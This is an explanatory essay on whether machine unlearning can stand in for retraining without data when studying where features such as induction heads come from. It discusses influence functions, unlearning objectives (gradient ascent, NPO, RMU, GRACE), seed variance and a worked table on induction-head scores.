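# Machine unlearning as a stand-in for retraining without data in interpretability studies

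## Retraining without data, and unlearning as its substitute

Machine unlearning changes a trained neural network so that it resembles a network trained without some chosen part of the data. It is usually done for legal or protective reasons. Some researchers also use it to find out what a body of training data did to a model, by unlearning that data and studying the resulting model. One fairly hard question of this kind is whether the LaTeX and XML in a language model's training data gave rise to its induction heads.

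LaTeX is the typesetting language of scientific papers, and XML is a format that wraps data in opening and closing tags. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head puts weights on the earlier positions and carries information forward from the heavily weighted ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token A appeared earlier with B after it, then at the next A the head raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such heads favour "sat on the mat". This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one records in each token's representation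 which token came before it, and the later one, the induction head proper, uses that record to find the token that followed A last time. The rule works for any A and B, unlike a stored table of common phrases.

LaTeX and XML were suspected of affecting these heads because *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) found repetitive text of that sort among the training samples with the largest estimated influence on them.

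### What retraining would show, and what it costs

The direct test is to strip the LaTeX and XML out of the training corpus, train a fresh network with the same architecture and settings on what remains, and look for induction heads. If there are none, the heads needed that data, at least under that training recipe. If they appear at the usual time and at full strength, they did not need it. If they appear late, the data affected when they formed but not whether they did. The initial weights and the order of the data are random, so a single run is weak evidence, and a careful experimenter would train several networks with the data and several without.

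Chen and colleagues did something close to this with Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. They masked the gradients of chosen samples during training so that those samples didn't affect the weights, and kept Pythia's original hyperparameters, data order and random seeds. They intervened only during the part of training when the heads form, and used only the four smallest models, from 14 million to 160 million parameters. Training and evaluation still took about 800 hours of A100 GPU time, and they give the amount of compute required as the main reason for stopping at 160 million.

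The computation required also grows with the number of questions, since each dataset being studied needs its own retrained model. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) studied what 48 datasets contributed to Llama-2-7B, a model more than forty times the size of the largest Pythia that Chen and colleagues retrained. Retraining without each dataset in turn would take 48 pretraining runs. They call retraining impractical at this scale and instead unlearn each dataset from the finished model.

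An influence function, an alternative that takes less compute, estimates from gradients alone how much a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. Zhao and colleagues object that such estimates treat samples as independent, whereas a skill such as mathematics may depend on many texts that are only useful together. This objection seems right for a whole corpus, but it is less clear how much it matters for a simple copying mechanism. Chen and colleagues use influence functions to identify the samples behind induction heads, but then check their selection by retraining, which adds back the compute that influence functions save.

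The unlearning route has a compact formal statement in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). The influence of a training dataset $\mathcal{Z}$ on a test dataset $\mathcal{Z}'$ is the change in test loss that unlearning $\mathcal{Z}$ brings about:

$$\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{Z}',\mathcal{Z})=\sum_{j}\big[L(z'_j,\theta_T)-L(z'_j,\theta_0)\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the weights of the trained model, $\theta_T$ the weights after $T$ steps of unlearning, and $L$ the loss on a test example $z'_j$. To study a feature instead, one replaces $L$ with a measure of that feature, such as a score for induction heads. The formula contains no retrained model, so reading $\mathcal{I}$ as the effect of having trained on $\mathcal{Z}$ assumes that $\theta_T$ is close to the weights that training without $\mathcal{Z}$ would have produced.

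### Three models and two sets of data

Papers on unlearning divide the full training data $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. Here the forget set is the LaTeX and XML. The training procedure is $\mathcal{A}$ and the unlearning procedure is $\mathcal{U}$. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) uses much the same symbols to define three models.

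The original model, with weights $\theta_{\text{orig}}$, comes from running $\mathcal{A}$ on all of $D$. The retrained model, with weights $\theta_{\text{retr}}$, comes from running $\mathcal{A}$ on the retain set alone, and some papers call it the oracle. The unlearned model, with weights $\theta_{\text{unl}}$, comes from applying $\mathcal{U}$ to the original model, usually with access to both the retain and forget sets. Because training is random, each procedure defines a distribution over networks, and any one network is a sample from it.

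Separating the two sets can be laborious. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. LaTeX also appears outside LaTeX files, for instance in forum posts about mathematics.

Machine unlearning grew out of requests to delete data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", entitles people to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. But *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) observes that erasing a stored record achieves little if a model trained on it still retains the patterns it learned from it. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model without the record, and unlearning began as a way to get the same result with less computation.

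In exact unlearning, the distribution of $\theta_{\text{unl}}$ equals the distribution of $\theta_{\text{retr}}$. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, stress that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard. Liu describes SISA, a simple scheme that does. It splits the training set into $N$ parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' predictions. To delete an example, the operator retrains only the model whose part contained it, which takes roughly $1/N$ of the compute of full retraining. This works well for deleting one person's photographs. It does little for the question about induction heads, because LaTeX scattered through all $N$ parts would require retraining all $N$ models, and SISA cannot be applied to a network that has already been trained as a single model.

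Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the finished model directly, usually by some variant of gradient ascent on the forget-set loss. Some methods related to differential privacy bound how far the result can be from that of retraining. Many of these bounds hold only for convex models or losses, as Liu notes, and deep networks are not convex. The methods used on language models in practice have no such guarantee, so "approximate" describes their aim rather than a known limit on the error.

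### Removing data's influence and removing a capability

The term "unlearning" is used for two different goals. One is to undo the influence of particular training examples, which is what both the person who wants a photograph removed and the researcher who asks about LaTeX have in mind. For both, success means matching a model retrained without those examples, whether or not anyone can afford to train it.

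The other project aims to remove a capability or a piece of knowledge, wherever the model got it. For example, a developer might want a model to lose hazardous knowledge, and can test for that knowledge with the questions in WMDP, a benchmark that Liu mentions. Xu and colleagues point out that requests like this need not identify any training subset, since the capability may come from records that nobody can list. The developer instead collects or writes texts that represent the unwanted knowledge and uses them as the forget set. Some or all of these texts may never have been in the training data.

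If $D_f$ and $D$ have no documents in common, removing $D_f$ leaves $D$ unchanged. "Retraining without the forget set" then just means training the original model again, so the retrained model gives no guidance. For example, someone could generate random token sequences, repeat each one, and train a model to predict the repeats badly. This might well wipe out the induction heads, and would then succeed as capability removal. But it would give no information about LaTeX, because the sequences were not in the model's original training data.

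Both projects use much the same fine-tuning methods, so the way to tell them apart is by where the forget set came from. An origin claim is a claim that a feature exists, or formed when it did, because of a given part of the training data. Supporting such a claim requires a forget set that was in the training data and covers the part in question.

### What a feature is and how to measure one

A feature is a property of the input, or a step of computation, that an identifiable part of a network represents or carries out. "This token has occurred before" could be a feature, if some pattern of activity in the model reliably occurs when it is true. The copying step of an induction head is also a feature. There are three common ways to measure a feature, and each measures something different.

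A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a network's internal activations while keeping the network fixed. If the probe learns to predict some property of the input, the activations contain information about that property in an easily readable form. Dolgova and colleagues test image classifiers this way. They freeze the representation of a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred everyday classes, and train a new linear layer on top of it to recognise the flowers in another collection, Flowers-102. The new layer's accuracy indicates how useful the representation is for telling flowers apart. A persistent weakness of probes is that they can pick up information the network never uses.

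For attention heads with a known job there are purpose-built scores. The usual one for induction heads, which *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls a standard metric, goes back to the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and record where each head puts its attention. The score is the average attention that a token gives to the place where induction would find the next token. Random tokens matter here, since no memorised phrase can help with them. Chen and colleagues use a shorter version, with a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens and a single repeat. If the sequence has length $L$ and $A_{t,u}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $u$, the score of a head on that sequence is

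$$s=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}A_{L+i,\,i+1}$$

Position $L+i$ holds the second copy of the $i$-th token, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy. A head that put all its attention from $L+i$ on $i+1$ would score 1. In the Pythia models, the score of a future induction head is near 0.1 early in training and then climbs steeply to between 0.4 and 0.5. The score measures only where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to, and they score copying separately.

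Many features don't correspond to a single attention head or neuron. To find them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a model's activations on each input as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope each direction will respond to one recognisable thing, and they measure how strongly it responds to the inputs that should trigger it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), for example, uses sparse autoencoders to find directions specific to one class of a classifier's inputs, then intervenes on those directions in models that have supposedly unlearned the class.

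### Outputs, relearning and internals

An unlearned model can substitute for the retrained one in some respects but not others, so it helps to distinguish three levels of comparison.

The unlearned model satisfies retrain equivalence at the level of outputs if its predictions agree with the retrained model's on the same inputs, within a stated tolerance. In the running example, the two models would have similar losses on ordinary prose and on LaTeX that neither trained on. Dolgova and colleagues treat output agreement as a weaker criterion than matching the retrained model's distribution. A classifier of the form $f(x)=W^{\top}\phi(x)$ shows why it is weaker, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation of the input and $W$ is the final layer. Suppose unlearning sets to zero the weights that $W$ gives to one coordinate of $\phi$. The predictions are then the same no matter what information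 that coordinate carries.

This is the simplest form of suppression, in which the information no longer shows in the outputs but stays in the weights. Removal is the stronger outcome, in which the weights hold no more of the information than a retrained model's would. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods for language models by which of these outcomes is intended. Suppression may be enough to keep hazardous answers from users, but an origin claim needs removal, because a suppressed feature is still present in a model that is supposed to lack it.

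The level of relearning concerns what happens when training resumes. In a relearning test, which work on safeguards calls a relearning attack, one fine-tunes the unlearned model, often on some of the forget set, and measures how fast the lost performance returns. A quick recovery suggests that some of the knowledge remained. But the model retrained without LaTeX would also learn it at some speed, helped by the rest of its training, so the relevant measure is the difference in speed between the two models. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, distinguish how easily knowledge can be recovered from whether it is gone or a method has merely inhibited its expression.

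At the level of internals, one measures the feature itself in both networks, here by computing the induction score of every head. Claims about where induction heads come from belong to this level, and the unlearned model can be misleading about them in two ways. It may still contain heads that the retrained model would lack, because the procedure only suppressed their effect. It may also have lost heads that would have formed without any LaTeX, because the procedure damaged more than intended. Such losses are called collateral damage, and to someone who has only the original and unlearned models to compare, they look exactly like evidence that the LaTeX was responsible.

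## What a claim about a feature's origin says

The claim "Induction heads come from LaTeX and XML" can be interpreted in at least four ways. A team able to retrain the model would have to measure something different to test each interpretation, and a result that refutes one may support another.

Let $S_D(t)$ be the induction score of a model's strongest head after $t$ steps of training on data $D$, averaged over random seeds. Training ends at step $T$, and $D_r$ is again the retain set, which here is everything except the LaTeX and XML.

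The strongest reading is an existence claim, that the heads would be absent at the end of training. If it is true, $S_{D_r}(T)$ should stay near 0.1, the level of the Pythia models before any induction head forms. A strength claim requires only that $S_{D_r}(T)$ end up below $S_D(T)$. The final models are enough to test either claim, but detecting a slightly weaker head takes many more models than detecting a missing one.

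On a timing claim, the heads would form later. Testing this requires saved checkpoints, a threshold $c$, and the first step at which the score reaches it:

$$\tau_D=\min\{t: S_D(t)\ge c\}$$

The claim is that $\tau_{D_r}>\tau_D$, and the final models give no information about it. A single early checkpoint can be misleading, because heads that form later and heads that never form both score about 0.1 at that point.

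On a substitution claim, the heads would form from other data if their original source were missing. For example, LaTeX may have supplied much of the gradient that built them in the original run, while source code would have supplied it otherwise. Deleting the LaTeX would then leave the final score unchanged, as it would if LaTeX had played no part. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare the effects of deleting the LaTeX alone, the code alone, and both together. If the score stays the same after each single deletion but falls after the joint one, the two sources are redundant.

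Several of these claims can hold at once. For instance, a substitute may be rarer than the deleted text, so the heads still form from it, but late. Readers told that a feature "comes from" some data will probably take this as an existence claim, which the best experiment on induction heads doesn't support.

### Mechanistic data attribution

That experiment is the retraining by Chen and colleagues. To choose which samples to delete or duplicate, they use an influence function restricted to the weights of one attention head:

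$$\mathcal{I}(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}L(z,\theta)^{\top}\;\hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\;\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}f(\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a training sample, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ is the weights of the head and $L$ is the ordinary training loss. The minus sign is there because the gradient of $L$ points in the direction that raises the loss on $z$, and training moves the weights the other way. The function $f$ measures how well the head performs its task. For an induction head, Chen and colleagues repeat random blocks of tokens and compute how much the head's output directly raises the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the token that followed the current one when it last appeared. The gradient of $f$ measures how sensitive $f$ is to each weight.

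The matrix $\hat H$ approximates the Hessian, the second derivatives of the training loss, within $\theta_{\text{sub}}$. If the weight on $z$ in training increases by a small amount $\epsilon$, the weights that minimise the loss shift by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. The inverse Hessian makes the shift larger in directions where the loss curves less, because moving the weights in those directions raises the loss on the rest of the data less. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of $f$ gives the change in the head's performance. A positive $\mathcal{I}(z)$ therefore means that more text like $z$ should strengthen the head.

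Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the restriction to one head, a text that helped only the previous-token head, on which the induction head relies, would not be counted as contributing to induction. The derivation also assumes weights at a minimum of the loss, but induction heads form early in training, far from any minimum. The scores are best used to choose which samples to test by retraining, which provides the actual evidence.

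For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored every sample from steps 1,000 to 1,999, about a million samples. For the three larger models, the window ran from the start of training to somewhere between steps 800 and 1,200. In the deletion runs, they masked the gradients of the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of those in the window. In the augmentation runs, they inserted duplicates of the highest-scoring samples at a chosen step. In the control runs, they did the same with random samples.

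Deleting the high-influence samples delayed or weakened the heads, duplicating them made the heads emerge earlier, and the random controls changed little. But the deletion and duplication runs eventually converged to similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the high-influence samples affect how fast the heads emerge, but that their eventual formation is a "collective property" of the training distribution.

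This is good evidence that the deleted samples were necessary for the heads to form on schedule. Chen and colleagues also call the samples necessary for the heads' development, which seems too strong, because models trained without those samples still developed the heads.

The experiment also does not settle whether the heads could form without any LaTeX or XML. Chen and colleagues chose samples by influence score rather than format, so the deleted tenth included program code, database rows and strings of meaningless characters, while any LaTeX or XML with a lower score stayed in. They estimate that the top tenth of samples accounts for up to half of the total positive influence, which leaves at least half in place. They also masked samples only inside the window.

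In a further run, they masked a random 95% of the samples in the 14-million-parameter model's window, and the induction score still rose. This suggests that the heads don't need much text. But random masking leaves the mixture unchanged, so the remaining 5% had the usual share of LaTeX and XML. Testing an existence claim about repetitive text would require removing that text and keeping the rest.

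They also tested the pattern separately from the format. A language model extracted templates from the high-influence samples and wrote scripts to generate new text from them. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores at the end of the training interval by roughly 10 to 16% in all four models. So the better-supported claim is that repetitive structure speeds up the formation of induction heads, and that LaTeX and XML are two common sources of it.

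### When other data can do the same work

Linguists who study language models often encounter the problem of substitution, because they routinely delete a grammatical construction from the training data and retrain. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains the reasoning for subjects that contain a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet are lost". A model trained without such subjects may still choose "are" over "is", because it was trained on "the keys to the cabinet" as an object and learned from simpler sentences that verbs agree with the main noun. If it still gets agreement right after the deletion, it must have learned the rule from other sentences.

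How much other data can substitute for the deleted examples depends on the feature. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that a parser matched to one of four grammatical phenomena. One was the use of words such as "anymore", which need a negation or something similar nearby. Models trained on 5.6 billion tokens scored 86% on this phenomenon with the matching sentences and 54% without them, where guessing would give 50%. At this training size, removing the sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four phenomena. The exception was the choice of quantifier after "there are", and the researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples of it.

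Facts behaved differently. To remove a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that named both Warsaw and Poland, and also the sentences that named only one of them if that name was not too common. Accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. This small drop is the net result of larger losses and gains, so it may overstate how redundant the corpus is. Of the 601 facts tested, the full model knew about 113. The filtered model failed on 52 of those, so it must have gained about 30 that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers, because a model trained without "Warsaw" in its data more easily picks "Prague" for the Czech Republic. But they trained one model per condition, with the data in a different order, and two such models would disagree on some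 facts even without a deletion.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026) ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on each of 15 grammatical phenomena to find out which data act as substitutes. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency. Deleting the influential sentences hurt performance more for every phenomenon and every initialisation, by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points on average.

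In one test, models had to make verbs agree with subjects such as "a sketch of lights". Deleting 60,000 sentences with that structure left accuracy at 90.0%, compared with 90.1% for the models trained on everything. Deleting 60,000 influential sentences without the structure lowered it to 80.4%. The first deletion removed only 13% of the sentences with that structure, so the result doesn't show that they don't matter.

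Influence scores can also hide redundancy, as Dai and colleagues note. If either of two groups of sentences would be enough on its own, giving one sentence less weight changes almost nothing, and every sentence in both groups may get a low score. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a text contributed nothing. Deleting the whole group and retraining is a safer test.

### What "trained without the data" leaves open

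Even with the claim and the forget set fixed, "the model trained without LaTeX and XML" could describe many models. For example, one must choose how long to train. If LaTeX and XML make up a tenth of the corpus, one can train for a tenth fewer steps or replace them with other text. Pythia's learning rate follows a schedule over 143,000 steps, so a shorter run also changes the learning rate unless one keeps the old schedule. Masking gradients avoids this by keeping the number of steps and the schedule the same.

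If heads form around step 1,000, a slightly shorter run hardly affects a claim that they exist, but the amount of text does matter for a claim about when they form. If heads form after a certain number of tokens, masking any 10% of the samples would delay them by about 11%, since $1/0.9\approx1.11$. A control run that masks the same number of random samples accounts for this delay. Chen and colleagues found that random masking had a negligible effect, so the delay in their deletion runs can't be due to the smaller quantity of text.

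No replacement for the removed LaTeX is neutral, so a study should name the one it used. Source code repeats its identifiers constantly and might supply the same repetition that the LaTeX did. Ordinary prose would supply less of it. A second pass over the retain set adds no new text but makes memorisation more likely. A more exact replacement would scramble the LaTeX documents to remove the repetition, but the experiment would then test the effect of repetition rather than of LaTeX.

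The forget set can also be chosen by source or by content. Removing a collection of scientific papers tests the effect of that collection, which is useful to someone deciding whether to license it. It can't support a claim about LaTeX in general, because LaTeX remains in forum posts and code repositories. Filtering by content usually removes too much or too little. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) accepts false positives to miss as few real examples as possible. Its filter for one rule about reflexives removes any sentence in which a word ending in "self" or "selves" comes after at least two nouns or pronouns. Though broad, this filter removes only 0.067% of the sentences. A comparably broad filter for repeated tokens would remove almost everything, because nearly every document contains them.

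If retraining keeps the original random seed, and so the same initial weights and data order, the comparison shows what one particular network would have become, whereas new seeds show what the training recipe tends to produce. Origin claims in papers are usually about the recipe. Keeping the data order is also difficult. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out that the software used for Pythia shuffles the documents and then packs them into sequences of fixed length. Deleting documents before packing would shift the boundaries of later sequences, so the new run would train on differently cut text even with the same seed. Masking whole sequences after packing avoids this.

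Finally, the new run can start from scratch or from a checkpoint. Starting from a checkpoint saves compute, but a model resumed at step 1,000 has already trained on the LaTeX and XML in the earlier steps. The result then shows only the effect of removing such text after step 1,000. If the earlier text had already helped the heads form, the experiment will understate the importance of LaTeX and XML.

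### How much one retrained model can prove

To see how much the seed alone matters, van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each size, which made ten runs per size including the original. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. The runs mostly developed alike, but when two models of the same size answered the same multiple-choice questions, their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss, and their accuracy was far from that of the other runs.

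The timing of attention heads seems more stable than their location. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the previous token across seeds of the same Pythia model, and finds that they develop on very similar schedules but vary considerably in which layer they end up in. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four runs of a small transformer. Every run had at least one induction head and one previous-token head, but two runs had only one of each. So the absence of a head at layer 3, position 3 of a retrained model is not evidence that it failed to form, since it may be elsewhere. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect in their largest model, where some heads grew stronger as deletion weakened others. Because of this variation, $S_D(t)$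 above uses the strongest head wherever it is, though a study of strength should also report the other heads.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that a circuit found in one model should not count as an account of its subject matter until it recurs under several initialisations. To see what several runs add to a claim about a feature's origin, suppose a team trains five models with LaTeX and XML in their training data and five without, using the same five seeds for both groups. For each model, they record the strongest head's final score and the step at which that score first reaches 0.3.

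| Seed | Final score, all data | Final score, no LaTeX/XML | Step reaching 0.3, all data | Step reaching 0.3, no LaTeX/XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 1,250 | 1,550 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1,350 | 1,650 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Mean | 0.456 | 0.420 | 1,300 | 1,660 |

The existence claim fails, since all five models trained without LaTeX and XML have a strong induction head. The timing claim is better supported, because each of those models reaches 0.3 later than every model trained on all the data. The mean delay is 360 steps (95% confidence interval about 230 to 490). The team would still need control runs with the same amount of random text removed before attributing the delay to the missing LaTeX and XML.

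It is harder to tell whether the heads differ in strength. The mean difference is 0.036, with a 95% interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.07. The heads may be slightly weaker without the LaTeX and XML, or the difference may be due to chance.

If the team had retrained only one model, their conclusion about strength would have depended on the seed. With seed 2 they would have compared 0.44 with 0.45 and concluded that the data made no difference. With seed 3 they would have compared 0.49 with 0.43 and reported a weakening of 12%. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because scores vary too much among the five models trained on all the data. The standard deviation of those scores is 0.027, so if such scores are roughly normal, a sixth model trained on all the data would score between 0.37 and 0.54 about 95% of the time. A single retrained model that scored anywhere in that range would be compatible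 with no effect. The same calculation for timing gives a range of 1,060 to 1,540 steps. All five retrained models fall outside it, so even one of them would have been fair evidence of a delay.

A single retrained model with a score of 0.1 would be far outside the range for strength, but it wouldn't prove an existence claim, because the calculation assumes that ordinary runs cluster around one value. If a fifth of ordinary runs failed to form the head for reasons unrelated to the data, a single failure would be unremarkable, but five failures out of five would have a probability of $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. A few successful runs can't rule out such failures, since even with a failure rate of two in five, four runs would all succeed about 13% of the time.

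Using the same seeds in both conditions gives each retrained model a partner, which can reduce the noise in the comparison, but it did so for only one of two similar tests in the results of Dai and colleagues. They kept one data order throughout and varied only the initialisation. For sentences like "those banks had not ever lied", the standard deviations over five initialisations were 4.6 points after the random deletion and 3.6 after the deletion of influential sentences. If the two sets of errors were independent, the differences would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4.6^2+3.6^2}\approx5.8$. The differences between partners had a standard deviation of 6.8. For a similar test with "only", pairing did help, giving 4.6 where independence would give about 8.1. Five runs give only rough estimates of a standard deviation, but these results show that a shared seed doesn't guarantee that two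 models stay close once their data differ.

Random controls also need repeating. In a different kind of experiment, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switched off attention heads in a trained Pythia model with a billion parameters. One random choice of heads gave a value of 36%, against a baseline of 4%. Eight other random choices averaged 8%, and the highest reached 28%. The first control alone would have given a badly wrong estimate of the effect of switching off heads at random. A random deletion of training text could be just as unrepresentative, and checking that requires more retraining.

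Few groups can afford to train as many models as Dai and colleagues did. They trained 275, each with 67 million parameters, to cover 15 phenomena, five initialisations and several kinds of deletion. The training took about 5,700 GPU-hours on H100s.

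## Unlearning a corpus: the procedure and when to stop

A team without the compute for so much retraining can instead fine-tune the finished model until it does badly on the corpus in question. To study induction heads, they would use LaTeX and XML documents from the training data as the forget set and choose an objective that raises the model's loss on them. They would also need a way to protect performance on other text and a rule for when to stop. Then they would compute the induction score of every head. They should repeat the whole procedure with a random sample of the training data as the forget set, because this kind of fine-tuning may damage the heads regardless of the text used.

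The forget set is usually only a sample of the corpus. For each of their 48 datasets, Zhao and colleagues unlearn 2,000 documents and treat the result as a model trained without the whole dataset. This works only if the damage spreads to the rest of the dataset. But damage that spreads from 2,000 LaTeX documents to the rest of a corpus will probably also spread to LaTeX the model learned elsewhere.

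### What the objectives push the model towards

None of the four common objectives below contains the retrained model or its outputs.

The simplest is gradient ascent. At step $i$ it takes a batch $z_i$ from the forget set and moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on it:

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}+\eta_i\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta_{i-1})$$

The step size is $\eta_i$. This is ordinary training with the sign flipped, but it doesn't retrace the original path, because the original gradients for the LaTeX were computed at different weights, between batches of other text. It also has no natural stopping point. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability and has no upper limit, so ascent pushes the probability of the forget text towards zero for as long as it runs. A model retrained without LaTeX would predict LaTeX only somewhat badly, because it would still have learned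 the English words in it, and would have learned about matching brackets from source code.

Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta)=\sum_{z\in D_r}L(z,\theta)-\lambda\sum_{z\in D_f}L(z,\theta)$$

Each forget document has a weight of 1 in the original training, 0 in retraining, and $-\lambda$ here. So for any positive $\lambda$, the objective improves as the model gets worse at LaTeX, whereas the retraining objective doesn't depend on how well the model does on it. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the retraining objective. But the original model already does well on the retain set, so its gradients there are small and further training on that set may take a very long time to remove anything.

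Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced a gentler form of ascent in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), usually shortened to NPO. They started from a method that trains a model to prefer one response over another and kept only the part about the rejected response. If $r(z)=p_\theta(z)/p_{\text{orig}}(z)$ is the probability that the current model gives to a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it, the loss is

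$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\in D_f}\Big[\log\big(1+r(z)^{\beta}\big)\Big]$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{z\in D_f}\big[w(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big],\qquad w(z)=\frac{2\,r(z)^{\beta}}{1+r(z)^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r=1$ and $w=1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As a text becomes less likely, $w$ shrinks and weakens the update. This makes NPO much less likely than gradient ascent to ruin the model, but the loss is still lowest when the forget text has zero probability.

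The point at which NPO slows down depends on $\beta$ and on text length. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight $w$ has fallen to about 0.013 once a text has become $e^{50}$ times less likely. That drop in likelihood raises the average loss per token by 1 for a 50-token text, but by only 0.05 for a 1,000-token text. Neither increase depends on how a model trained without the text would behave.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which appeared in the same 2024 paper as the WMDP benchmark, works on internal activations. It picks a layer, a random unit vector $u$ and a scale $c$. With $h_\theta(x_t)$ as the layer's activations at token $t$ of text $x$, it minimises

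$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\,t}\big\|h_\theta(x_t)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r,\,t}\big\|h_\theta(x_t)-h_{\text{orig}}(x_t)\big\|^2$$

The first term of RMU's loss pushes the activations on every token of the forget set towards the same random vector. The second keeps the activations on other text as they were in the original model. Retraining without LaTeX would not send the activations on LaTeX to one arbitrary point. RMU is a particularly poor choice for a study of features, since it directly overwrites the representations being measured.

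The terms that protect other text cause a less obvious problem. Suppose that LaTeX did give rise to the induction heads. These heads also help to predict ordinary prose, where names and phrases recur, so a model retrained without LaTeX would lack the heads and have a higher loss on prose. An objective that holds the loss on prose at its original level works against removing them. So does the second term of RMU, which preserves whatever the original model computes on ordinary text, including anything it learned from LaTeX. The more widely a model uses a feature, the more strongly these terms protect it. This biases the method against finding that a general mechanism came from the forget set, and researchers tend to be most interested in general mechanisms.

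### GRACE: 48 corpora and one model

For Llama-2-7B, Zhao and colleagues used a procedure they call GRACE, which alternates between gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on other text. That text comes from RedPajama, an open reproduction of the first Llama model's training data, with the target corpus removed. Nine tenths of it is available for retraining, and one tenth is a development set.

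During ascent, they monitor perplexity on the development set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. When perplexity on the development set rises above its original level, they pause the ascent and train on the retain text until it recovers, drawing 30,000 fresh documents in each round. Then they resume the ascent.

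To test the procedure, they unlearned the mathematical part of Wikipedia and measured perplexity on nine subjects.

| Wikipedia subject | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 | 403% |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 94% |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 | 23% |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 21% |
| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 | 15% |
| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 12% |
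| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 | 8% |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 2% |

Zhao and colleagues note that the damage was greater for subjects that seem intuitively closer to mathematics. They describe psychology, history, law and linguistics as unaffected, but psychology rose by 15%, compared with 21% for economics, which they count as affected. The development set can't prevent such rises because its score is an average over all of RedPajama, which can hold steady while the model gets worse on a small part of the text. The rise for physics could mean that mathematical articles help a model learn physics, or only that ascent damaged weights that both subjects use.

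They then unlearned each of the 48 datasets and tested the resulting models on 31 benchmarks. The datasets included Wikipedia, books, fields of science, 15 programming languages and 17 kinds of algorithm. They concluded, among other things, that books and code on GitHub affect an unusually wide range of abilities, and that both mathematical text and code matter for mathematical reasoning.

None of Zhao and colleagues' checks uses a model trained without the corpus, and they leave training from scratch to future work. Their appendix on validity reports the change in loss on individual tokens of a Python statement after unlearning Python or one of five other languages. The loss rose most after unlearning Python, while unlearning the other languages mainly affected comments and shared keywords. This is evidence that the damage is selective, but a selective procedure can still unlearn far too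 much.

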